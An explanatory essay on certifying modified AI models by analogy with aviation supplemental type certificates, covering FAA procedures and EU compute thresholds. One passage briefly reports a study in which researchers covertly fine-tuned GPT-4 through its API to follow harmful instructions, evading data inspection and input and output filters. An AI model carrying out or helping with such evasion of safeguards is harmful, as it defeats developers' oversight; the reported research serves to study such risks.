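# Certifying modified AI models: what supplemental type certificates for aircraft show about dividing responsibility and evidence

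## Modified models, and how aviation treats modified aircraft

A supplemental type certificate (STC) is an aviation regulator's approval of a major change to an aircraft, engine or propeller whose design the regulator has already certified. The applicants are often independent companies that design winglets, avionics or cabin interiors for aircraft that others built, and they need an STC before anyone may fly with the change. A similar trade has developed in artificial intelligence (AI). Few organisations can afford to train a large AI model from scratch, so thousands of others take a model that somebody else trained, change it, and sell or use the changed version. Aviation has detailed rules on who must show that a modified product is safe, while AI has only a few, recent rules.

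In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company that supplies software to hospitals downloads a base model, meaning an AI model as its original developer released it. The developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the supplier can alter them. The supplier trains the model further on clinical notes until it can interpret the abbreviations that ward doctors use. It then adds a tool that looks up a patient's medicines and drafts a prescription, and sells the package. Before signing, one hospital asks who can show that the product is safe, and with what evidence. The original developer tested the base model, perhaps thoroughly, but not with these notes or this tool. The supplier knows its notes and tool, but has at best a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. The hospital knows only what the developer and supplier choose to tell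 it.

### What a modifier can change

The supplier is a modifier because it changed another organisation's product and now supplies the changed version. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls this role a "downstream developer" and defines it broadly, to include changes to a model's weights and to the software around it.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of them. With adapters, a method that requires less computing, the modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set that works alongside them. The answers then come from a combination of weights that the developer did not test. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model produces answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

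Two further methods alter the weights with little or no training. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, so the result may have more than one original developer. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, so the model can run on cheaper machines. A firm that quantizes a model usually wants its behaviour to stay the same, but the process slightly changes nearly every weight.

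A wrapper is the set of instructions, tools, data sources and filters that a modifier places around the model without changing its weights. Examples include a standing instruction to answer as a pharmacist would, a search through the hospital's own drug list, and a filter that blocks certain replies. The hospital supplier fine-tuned the model and then wrapped it.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank such techniques by how deeply they customise a model. Prompts rank lowest, followed by settings such as "temperature" (which controls how random the answers are), retrieval from the customer's own documents, fine-tuning, and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The ranking reflects technical depth fairly well but is a poor guide to risk. Williams and colleagues summarise work by Davidson and colleagues, who compared various cheap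 enhancements, including prompting and tool use, with extra training. Matching the improvement from most of these enhancements would have taken more than five times the original training computation, and for many it would have taken more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The supplier's prescribing tool could therefore matter more than its fine-tuning, even though the tool doesn't change the model's weights.

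Modifiers can also do unintended damage. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, fine-tuning models on harmless, widely used data weakened their safety training.

How much a modifier can change a model, and how much it can find out about it, depends on the kind of access it has. Open weights are a file that anyone may download. The modifier runs the model on its own machines and can apply every method above, while the original developer cannot monitor the changes or take the file back. With interface access, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the modifier sends requests and receives answers through a software interface, usually called an API. Some developers also fine-tune the model on data that customers upload. The developer can refuse the data, monitor use or cut the customer off, but these controls can be evaded. In another study that Williams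 and colleagues cite, Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface to follow harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of training data and the filters on inputs and outputs.

Open weights help a firm show that its model is safe, because the firm can test the model without limit, look inside it and keep the exact version it started from. But the weights come without the training data, the failed tests or the developer's reasons for thinking the model safe, much as an aircraft comes without its load calculations. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, but may exempt those who release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The hospital supplier may therefore have complete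 access to the model but very little documentation.

### The aviation roles and their nearest counterparts

The manufacturer designs an aircraft and holds its type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. A different firm that designs a major change holds a supplemental type certificate (STC) for that change. An installer, usually a maintenance organisation, fits the change to a particular aircraft, and an operator such as an airline flies it. The regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves both designs. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, an STC approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. For its own changes, the manufacturer can instead seek an amendment to its type certificate. The FAA revised the rules for both routes because manufacturers were proposing fewer completely new designs and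 more changed versions of old ones (FAA, 2000), and AI is now in roughly the same position.

| Role in aviation | In the hospital case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate holder | The original developer of the base model | The developer holds no certificate, and no regulator has accepted its tests |
| STC holder | The supplier, as modifier | The supplier needs nobody's approval for the change to the model as such |
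| Installer | Whoever connects the product to the hospital's records, often the supplier itself | A workshop fits a change to one aircraft at a time; a supplier can send the same file to every customer in an afternoon |
| Operator | The hospital | Hospital staff may rewrite the instructions or add a data source, and so become modifiers too |
| Regulator | No single body | A medical device regulator may have to clear the finished product, but nobody certifies the base model |

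The comparison with aircraft is also weaker because AI models are modified too often for any regulator to examine each change as closely as the FAA examines a new cargo door. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, held more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

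The regulator's row is the weakest, and it weakens the others. An STC incorporates the original type certificate by reference and supplements a design that the regulator has already checked against known rules. No regulator issues type certificates for AI models, so a modifier has no approved baseline to which it could attach its own evidence.

The US executive order of June 2026 states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government requires permission in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which ended public access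 to them. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but the events it lists do look like an informal permission system. They do not amount to certification, because the administration has kept its framework secret and a decision to allow one release gives a modifier no published standard and no findings to build on.

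Congress had not settled the matter by October, when *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared a draft bill from Anthropic with the stricter FRONTIER Act. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not require prior approval of the design. The European Commission interprets the Act as placing those duties on a modifier only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

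### Proposals to borrow from aircraft certification

Most authors who look to aviation for a way to regulate AI draw on the type certificate. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime for the most capable models, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an earlier and much more detailed design. A new federal agency would agree with the developer on a certification basis, the exact set of rules that the model must meet. The agency would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and then approve the model for stated conditions of use, and all other uses would be illegal. Fine-tuning during certification would require the developer to repeat a large and representative share of the tests already done. But the plan covers the model itself, not the systems and applications that others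 derive from it. The whole process runs between the agency and the developer, so the hospital supplier has no obvious place in it.

Williams and colleagues discuss the STC in a short appendix that also covers generic drugs and food additives. They conclude from it that a regulator should judge a modification by its effect on the whole model and scrutinize larger changes more closely. They also describe the STC as the route that manufacturers must take, which overlooks the amended type certificate. This mistake matters a little for AI because an original developer updating its own model has all the records at hand, unlike an outsider.

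Williams and colleagues' main proposal comes closer to a working scheme, though they do not base it on aviation. Certain modifiers would register with an authority and show either that the change does not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards deal with the risk. They could show the former by demonstrating that the developer's original safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe, still holds. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and add this scheme only if modified models kept causing harm. It would cover modifiers who knowingly altered safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. It might not cover a supplier that weakened the safeguards by accident and did not notice.

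A proposal from the campaign group ControlAI resembles an STC more closely in form. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* does not mention aircraft, but it would require firms that build on a licensed model to get an "application licence", with automatic approval where the change brings no significant gain in capability. That test suits the group's concern with extremely powerful AI. It would do little for the hospital, because a model that had become worse at noticing a dangerous dose would have gained no capability and would be approved automatically.

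Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that approval regulation may fit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Modification makes defining it harder. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements can carry over to the documents that govern AI systems but not to the systems themselves. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to copy aviation's methods of proof, but a weaker reason not to copy the way aviation decides which firm must produce which proof, which is largely what the STC is for. The published literature so far offers an analogy and some related ideas, but no worked-out STC regime for AI. The matching of roles in the table above is extrapolated from aviation practice and is not an established proposal.

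### Holding the evidence and bearing the responsibility

In aviation, one company regularly holds the evidence that a product is safe while another is responsible for its safety. Discussions of modified models often conflate these two roles. The manufacturer holds the original aircraft's design data (drawings, loads, analyses and test results). The applicant for a supplemental type certificate (STC) must show that the changed aircraft complies, whether or not the manufacturer shares that data. The applicant's responsibility also continues after approval. A special US rule on fuel tank safety, printed at the start of eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, applies to type certificate holders and to STC holders whose changes may affect the fuel tank system, so a firm may have to evaluate a system it did not design.

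In the hospital case, three parties hold the evidence. The original developer knows what went into the base model and how it behaved in tests. The supplier has the clinical notes and the results of any tests it ran on the finished product. The hospital will learn, over months, which draft prescriptions its doctors had to correct. Responsibility is not divided in the same way, and there is more than one kind. Hacker and Holweg distinguish the duties a regulator enforces from liability to a person who is harmed, and a firm that has met its regulatory duties may still be liable.

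Hacker and Holweg also propose dividing the testing. The original developer would test the base model in general conditions with standard measures, and the modifier would test the adapted model in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, the parties can rerun a harmful request on it. If the base model behaves properly, Hacker and Holweg think it is reasonable to trace the fault to the modifier's changes or to how the modifier applied the model.

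This works well when the fault is plainly on one side, as in their example of a maintenance assistant that draws on outdated manuals, but less well when the fault comes from the combination. Suppose the base model always prompts for a child's weight before suggesting a dose. It is then fine-tuned on clinical notes that are accurate but seldom record weight, and it stops prompting for it. Rerunning the case on the base model would clear the developer, checking the notes would reveal no errors, and the prescribing tool works as designed. The supplier is clearly responsible for the product, but to find the fault before a patient is harmed, it would have to know that the base model prompted for weight and that safe prescribing depended on this.

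## How a supplemental type certificate is obtained and what it covers

In aviation, whoever changes an aircraft must look for faults that come from the combination of old and new, like the missing question about a child's weight in the hospital example. The US rules are in part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Four short sections deal most directly with STCs, and in June 2026 eCFR gave their content as follows:

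- **21.113** determines who must apply. A manufacturer that makes a major change to its own certified design may apply for an STC or for an amendment to its type certificate. Anyone else must apply for an STC.
- **21.115** sets out what the applicant must show, namely that the altered product meets the airworthiness requirements, and also those on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency if the change affects them. The applicant must inspect and test the change and declare that the test article matches the design.
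- **21.117** entitles the applicant to an STC once the FAA finds that it has met the first two sections. It also defines what the certificate consists of.
- **21.120** requires an STC holder who lets somebody else use the certificate to alter an aircraft to give that person written permission.

For example, a small avionics firm might want to sell airlines a satellite antenna for the roof of an airliner that is already in service and that another company designed. The antenna would add weight and drag, draw electrical power, transmit radio signals, and need a new hole in the pressurised skin for its cable.

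### Which changes need an STC

Section 21.93 divides design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. Replacing an old antenna with a nearly identical one in the same holes might be a minor change, which the firm could get approved by a simpler method acceptable to the FAA. Installing the satellite antenna is a major change because it requires cutting a hole in the pressurised skin, which affects structural strength.

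The applicant first classifies the change, and it has an obvious interest in the cheaper classification. The classification then needs the FAA's agreement, according to *Type Certification* (2023), the agency's internal order on how its staff should run these projects. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the applicant needs a new type certificate instead of an STC.

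Mechanics and operators also use a "field approval", in which an FAA inspector approves the technical data for a major repair or alteration to one aircraft. An alteration qualifies only if it is not a major change to the type design, which is the engineering definition of the product. The FAA says the industry often misunderstands this distinction, and it gives inspectors a flow chart to stop applicants from using field approvals for changes that need an STC.

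### Showing compliance and finding compliance

Section 21.20 requires the antenna firm to show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and sign a statement that it has complied. Under section 21.21, the FAA then examines the design, completes its tests and inspections, and decides whether the product meets the requirements. Both sections apply to STCs because an STC is a type certificate under US law.

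The firm therefore chooses its methods, does the engineering and pays for the tests, and the FAA judges the result. Under the FAA's *Guide for Obtaining a Supplemental Type Certificate* (2007), the agency is responsible for reviewing an applicant's data but not for developing the applicant's analytical methods. It keeps no list of approved analyses or computer programs, so a firm that uses a well-established stress program must still show that the results are valid for its own antenna on this particular airliner. By the same reasoning, a hospital software supplier could not rely on a well-known benchmark without showing that it measures what matters on a ward.

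FAA staff stay directly involved where a decision is critical to safety, where the rules need an addition or an exception, and where a finding is unusual. They may leave many of the remaining findings to authorised individuals or delegated organisations.

Under section 21.117, an applicant that meets the requirements is "entitled" to the certificate, and those requirements do not include the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer therefore cannot veto the change, though it can make an outsider's work harder by withholding its design data.

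### The antenna from application to certificate

The FAA's 2007 guide divides the process into five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation, and the period after certification. The agency has since reorganised its offices, but its 2023 order keeps the same phases.

The firm first describes the project to its local certification office, pointing out anything unusual. It then submits an application form and a certification plan. The plan describes the antenna and its installation, the rules the firm thinks apply, how it will show compliance with each, the tests, the schedule, and how it will support the antenna in service. The FAA used to recommend that applicants share such a plan and now requires it. Before official testing starts, the FAA must be satisfied that successfully carrying out the plan would show compliance. The plan can change later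 with the FAA's agreement, but neither side can easily change the standard after seeing the results.

An early task is to settle the changed aircraft's certification basis, the set of rules it must meet. The airliner's type certificate data sheet lists the rules that the original design met. Section 21.101 starts from the rules in force on the date of the new application. It allows older versions if the change is not "significant", if it does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. Adding the antenna would probably not count as a significant change, so the firm could mostly use the versions that the original airliner met.

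A single aircraft may therefore have to meet rules from different dates. The guide includes a sample STC for an invented company that converts Boeing 737-300 passenger aircraft into freighters. In that sample, the new cargo door must meet the latest rules, while the original type certificate's version of the rules still applies to flight and ground loads. If a change has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

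The firm next draws up a compliance checklist, which pairs each applicable rule with a method of showing compliance and with the document that will contain the evidence. Part 25 contains the standards for large airliners, and a few lines of the antenna checklist might look like this:

| Rule | What the firm must show | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 25.305 | The skin around the hole, with its reinforcing plate, can carry the required loads | Analysis, ground test |
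| 25.571 | Fatigue cracks near the hole will not cause a catastrophic failure | Analysis |
| 25.581 | A lightning strike on the antenna will not endanger the aircraft | Analysis, ground test |
| 25.1431 | The transmitter will not disturb other electronic equipment | Ground test, flight test |
| 25.1529 | Mechanics will have instructions for the antenna and the skin around it | Inspection of documents |

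The firm can also argue from similarity to a design the FAA has already certified, or ask for an exemption. If it marks a rule as not applicable, it must give a reason. This makes the firm consider rules it might otherwise have overlooked, but the checklist covers only existing requirements, so it would include the missing question about weight only if that question were already one of them.

The firm then sends the FAA two kinds of data. Descriptive data define the antenna and its installation through drawings, materials, dimensions and manufacturing processes. Substantiating data show that this design meets the rules, and include stress calculations, an electrical load analysis and test reports. Before calculating stresses, the firm must determine the loads on the fuselage in flight, on landing and on the ground, and get the FAA to approve them. These loads depend on the weight, balance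 and aerodynamics of an aircraft that someone else designed.

An FAA engineer who already has relevant data from an earlier approval may waive the requirement for the applicant to repeat a test. The FAA records its reasons but does not show the applicant the data or reveal whose they were. It can grant these waivers because it keeps, or can call for, the evidence behind every certificate. No AI regulator has a comparable archive for base models, so a modifier cannot be excused from a test on the basis of a competitor's or developer's confidential results.

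The conformity inspection then establishes whether the test article matches the drawings. Without it, a successful test might be evidence about a different design. The firm inspects everything it will test and signs a statement of conformity, and an FAA inspector or designee checks that work. Nobody may alter the article between this inspection and the official test unless the FAA agrees. If inspectors find a discrepancy before the FAA's flight tests, the firm must correct it and repeat any test the discrepancy could have affected.

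A compliance inspection checks whether the installation meets the rules. If mechanics run the antenna cable exactly where the drawing shows it, the installation passes the conformity inspection, but it fails the compliance inspection if that route is too close to a hydraulic line. A modifier that has an AI model's weights can easily do the equivalent of a conformity inspection by comparing digital fingerprints to confirm that the file it supplies is the file it tested. A modifier with only interface access cannot do this and has to trust the developer not to change the model.

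The firm writes a step-by-step plan for each test, with pass and fail criteria, and the FAA or its designee approves the plan beforehand. On the ground, the firm might transmit at full power while an authorised witness watches for disturbance to the navigation and flight instruments. The modified aircraft no longer matches an approved design, so the firm needs an experimental airworthiness certificate to fly it. The firm's own pilots fly first and report the results. If the FAA wants to verify them, it assesses the risks and issues a type inspection authorization, an internal document listing what its inspectors and pilots should check. An FAA pilot or designee may then repeat some or all of the flights. For a large antenna, they might look for vibration, lost performance and interference with navigation, but a small antenna might need little flight testing.

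The firm also has to correct the aircraft's documents. If the antenna changes any limit, procedure or performance figure, the firm writes a flight manual supplement for the pilots. If the extra drag increases fuel consumption, for example, the FAA requires the firm either to publish new figures or to prohibit pilots from using the old ones and state that they are no longer approved. A modifier of an AI model could face the same choice over the developer's published test results, which customers may otherwise assume still apply.

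Maintenance instructions must cover the antenna and the parts of the aircraft it affects, such as the skin around the hole. Mechanics may need to inspect that skin for cracks at set intervals. The FAA approves any mandatory limits of this kind, and it must accept the remaining instructions before a modified aircraft may return to service. If the existing instructions need no changes, the applicant can submit an assessment showing this instead.

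The FAA issues the STC once it is satisfied with the final data. The certificate is only a few pages long. It identifies the original type certificate and the aircraft models, describes the change by reference to a dated list of drawings, and sets out the certification basis and any limitations. One standard limitation requires a check that the antenna is compatible with earlier modifications to the same aircraft. The STC normally has no expiry date and stays in force unless the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it.

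### Why the certificate includes the original aircraft

Section 21.117 makes the original type certificate part of the STC, alongside the FAA's approval of the change. An STC for an antenna on an airliner therefore includes the airliner's type certificate. Nobody can judge whether the antenna is safe to fly with without knowing which aircraft it will be installed on.

Aviation has a separate approval for equipment on its own. The firm might buy an antenna whose maker holds an authorisation under a technical standard order, a minimum performance standard for a type of equipment. The authorisation covers the antenna itself and saves the firm from inspecting it again for conformity, but does not permit anyone to install it. The firm must still show that the antenna works safely in this position on this aircraft, and must test any functions that the standard does not cover. Similarly, tests of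 the hospital supplier's medicine look-up tool might show that it always returns the right entry, but not what the model does with that entry when it drafts a prescription.

Including the original certificate also reduces what the firm must prove. The firm must show compliance for the change and for the affected area, meaning every part or behaviour of the aircraft that the change alters directly or indirectly. For everything else, it can rely on the FAA's findings from the airliner's original certification. It does not have to prove again that the landing gear works if the antenna does not affect it. But the firm has to know how far the effects extend. The antenna adds weight where it is mounted, but it also adds electrical load to generators elsewhere in the aircraft, and radio interference may reach equipment that has no physical connection to the antenna.

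### Approval for one aircraft or for many

The firm must decide early how widely it wants to use its STC. A "one-only" STC covers a single aircraft, identified by serial number. For this type, the FAA accepts marked photographs, sketches and written descriptions instead of full engineering drawings, because nobody will need to reproduce the installation. It still requires the same level of safety as for any other STC.

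A "multiple" STC covers two or more aircraft, and its data must be good enough for others to make the parts and repeat the installation accurately. The antenna firm needs this kind because it wants to sell to many airlines. If it started with a one-only STC, it would have to improve the data and apply for a new certificate to cover more aircraft. The FAA will not issue the same applicant a series of one-only STCs for the same modification.

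Approval for many aircraft of one model does not cover other models, which may have different skins, electrical systems and instruments. For some changes, the FAA issues an STC with an approved model list, and the holder can have makes and models added to the list without amending the certificate. The holder must still substantiate the installation for aircraft with different type certificates. Most of these STCs are for small aeroplanes, often for avionics.

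The FAA also defines a "non-interference" STC, for equipment that provides a convenience or function the rules do not require on that aircraft. An antenna used only for passengers' internet access might qualify, but one that the crew needed for required communications would not.

The distinction between approving a change for one aircraft and for many is less clear when applied to software. A supplier can easily copy a model file, but installations may still differ because each hospital has its own records, drug list and local instructions. Evidence from one hospital would then support something closer to a one-only approval, even if every hospital received the same file.

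### What the STC holder owns and what stays with the manufacturer

Once the antenna is in service, its design has one responsible firm and the original airliner has another. The antenna firm, as STC holder, has:

- the certificate, which it may transfer to another company;
- the drawings, analyses and test results for the antenna, which the FAA treats as the firm's property and does not release without its consent;
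- the right to install the antenna or sell it for installation, and to seek FAA approval to produce the parts;
- the right to let others use the STC, with written permission that identifies the aircraft, the certificate and the permitted user;
- responsibility for the design and quality of all parts associated with the STC;
- the duty to supply maintenance instructions and later changes to them, and to preserve the design records permanently;
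- the duty to report specified dangerous failures of the products or parts it makes, within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred, and to submit design changes if the FAA finds the installation unsafe and requires them.

The manufacturer keeps:

- the original type certificate and the right to apply to amend it;
- the airliner's design data, since an STC gives its holder no right to see them, although the two companies may agree to share them;
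- the right to build new aircraft of that type, or to license another company to do so;
- the duties to supply maintenance instructions for the original design, report its dangerous failures, and develop corrections that the FAA requires.

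## When a modified version counts as a new product

The antenna firm can rely on the airliner's original certificate because an airliner with a new antenna is, in nearly every respect, the aircraft that the FAA already approved. A firm that moved the engines from the wings to the tail could not rely on it as much. Aviation regulators therefore grade changes by how much of the original approval still applies. For AI models, the EU relies mainly on a single computation threshold, and aviation's experience with numerical limits gives some reason to doubt that approach.

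### Minor, major, significant and substantial

Besides minor and major changes, the US rules include categories for significant changes (section 21.101) and substantial changes (section 21.19). These two terms sound alike, but their consequences differ considerably.

| Grade | Definition | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on any characteristic that bears on airworthiness | A simpler approval method | A nearly identical antenna in the same holes |
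| Major | Every other change | Full approval, which for an outsider means an STC | The satellite antenna |
| Significant | A major change that alters the general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions used for certification | The change and its affected area must generally meet the newest rules | A passenger aircraft converted to carry cargo |
| Substantial | A change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance" | A new type certificate for the whole product | Two wing-mounted engines in place of four |

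An outside firm can make a significant change under an STC. The firm mainly loses the general option of using older rules, but it can still use the other exceptions in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*. A substantial change is far more burdensome.

The regulation names three tests for a significant change but doesn't define them. The FAA set up a committee of manufacturers, modifiers and other specialists to review the rule, and in July 2026 the committee proposed definitions in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The general configuration is the product's basic layout, which changes if turboprops replace piston engines. The principles of construction are the materials and manufacturing processes. Switching a whole wing from metal to composite changes them, but switching a single part does not.

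The assumptions used for certification are the operating conditions, environments, behaviours and intended uses under which the manufacturer showed that its design complied. A change invalidates them when it creates or alters hazards so much that the original way of showing compliance no longer works. Flying in icing conditions for the first time or reducing the minimum crew could do this.

According to the committee, some people in the industry think the FAA uses the assumptions test as a "wild card" for calling changes significant. The test's breadth also makes it the most useful of the three for software. The hospital supplier keeps the base model's architecture, so the model's configuration and construction look much the same as before. But suppose the original developer tested the model as an assistant whose answers a person reads and then forgets. Using the model to draft prescriptions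 carries hazards that those tests did not address. The supplier can see this without measuring anything, provided the developer has written down its assumptions.

### How small changes add up

Before the early 1940s, even an alternative engine required a new type certificate, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997). Safety standards changed slowly then, so applying again was not much of a burden. Once the standards began to change quickly, the requirement discouraged improvements, including some that would have made aircraft safer. The FAA's predecessor therefore limited the requirement to extensive changes.

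That led to the opposite problem. A manufacturer could amend one certificate repeatedly, changing little each time, until the newest model was very different from the original but did not have to meet many of the newer standards. The FAA changed the rule in 2000. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) attributes the new rule to incremental changes that had added up to significant differences. Since then the agency has had to consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

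The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), an earlier report by the same committee, gives an example of how successive changes add up. A manufacturer lengthens an aircraft to fit one more row of seats, which raises its maximum take-off weight by 9%. It then updates the cockpit displays, and later adds another 10% to the weight. Ten percent has historically been the line between significant changes and lesser ones, so each increase might be classed as not significant on its own. The committee would count the total increase as 19%, because the manufacturer had not at any point updated the loads and structure rules that applied to the aircraft. It would also treat STCs that work only in combination as a single change, so that an applicant could not split a large modification into small ones.

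For substantial changes, it remained unclear which earlier version the new one should be compared with. Applicants usually chose the version immediately before it, so a design could keep changing indefinitely without needing a new certificate. Congress ordered a review in 2020, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a late version of a design the FAA first certified in the 1960s. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), written by a group of aviation authorities from several countries, proposed comparing each new version with a "reference type design", normally the design as first certified.

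The July 2026 addendum develops this idea. A reference type design would be a configuration for which the manufacturer has documented that the whole product complies with the standards of a single date. A change would be substantial if the resulting product differed so much from that reference that the applicant had to produce nearly all the compliance data again. The FAA would still use the version the applicant wanted to change as the baseline for deciding whether a change was significant. A manufacturer could also establish a new reference design by showing that a later version complied in full, and the FAA would then measure further changes against that version.

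The committee "does not generally favor" the concept and offers this definition as a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead. Its reluctance is partly financial, since many of its members make or modify aircraft and it expects many existing products to be already close to or past the limit. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, but in August 2026 section 21.101 contained none of these proposals.

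AI models can drift in the same way, often because several firms modify them in turn. One company fine-tunes a base model, another fine-tunes the result, and a third quantizes it. Each can truthfully tell its customers that it changed very little. Comparing the final model with the last version that somebody tested as a whole would reveal the drift, if such a version exists and somebody kept the results.

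### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but it does not specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the "provider" of the modified model, and takes on the Act's duties for it, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

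The Commission sets a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities associated with systemic risk, and the Commission generally considers a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP to be general-purpose if it produces language, images or video.

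The threshold applies only to anyone other than the original developer. If the developer distils, quantizes or merges its own model after the main training run, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, it may be unclear which of them made the change, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

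The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives the same figure of 10²³ FLOP, although it dates the guidelines to 2026 and the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but Mayer Brown's summary of it includes no change for modifiers of general-purpose models.

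The effect of the threshold is easiest to see with numbers. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six stands for about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Suppose the hospital supplier takes a 70-billion-parameter model that the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of clinical notes.

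- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The supplier is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the test for full fine-tuning depends only on the number of tokens. To cross the threshold, the supplier would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, and a collection of clinical notes that large is hard to imagine.

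If the supplier could not find out or estimate the original compute, the lower fallback would apply, because this model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would fall to about 80 billion tokens, and the fine-tune would still be roughly 800 times too small to reach it. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

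### Whether computation is the right measure

The argument for a compute threshold is that firms can measure compute, that they can predict whether they will exceed the threshold, and that risk rises with compute.

Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but many modifications involve no training. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of data in one number, which a firm can usually work out from its own records. The Stack reported a Commission spokesperson's view that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether the rules cover them. Adding a filter, an instruction or a tool uses no training compute, so the measurement is zero however much the addition changes the product.

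A modifier can also calculate compute before starting, but it cannot know how a model will behave until it has trained and tested it. Setting the threshold as a fraction also treats large and small models alike, because the same data require more compute on a larger model. But firms can plan around a threshold only if the regulator does not keep changing it. The draft that the Commission put out for consultation in spring 2025 set a fixed limit for modifiers of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that meant about seven billion tokens. By July the limit for the same model was five trillion tokens. The Commission also reserves the right to judge individual cases, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

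The premise about risk is the weakest. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, in a way that the original developer of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably have foreseen. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a little extra training leaves a model much the same, which the rule also depends on. The experiments that Williams and colleagues summarise suggest otherwise, since cheap fine-tuning weakened safety training and tools made models much more capable. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

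Aviation once had a numerical rule of this kind. In the early 1950s, a firm converted a popular four-seat aircraft from one engine to two under an amended certificate. The conversion made the aircraft considerably more complex and greatly affected its handling. In response, the regulator required a new type certificate for any change in the number of engines. It later decided not to count small auxiliary engines, and it granted many exemptions. Section 21.19 no longer mentions the number of engines.

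The committee considered single-number tests again in 2024 and rejected them. The Cessna 560XL had grown by up to 87% in thrust or weight, and Airbus's single-aisle family by about 30%, but neither had needed anything close to a complete reinvestigation, so no single percentage would suit both. For large airliners, the committee preferred to call a change substantial when it affects at least three of five characteristics: the main physical layout, the airframe's dimensions or structure, critical systems, the principle of propulsion, and thrust or weight (by more than 45%).

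Compute could still serve as one sign among several. A regulator might treat every modification above the one-third compute threshold as a new model and apply other tests below it. The wording of the guidelines allows this, because the actual test is significant change and compute is only an indicator of it. The European Commission's Q&A page is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A firm planning its compliance will probably follow the Q&A page because its rule is simpler.

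### Tests of behaviour, purpose and safeguards

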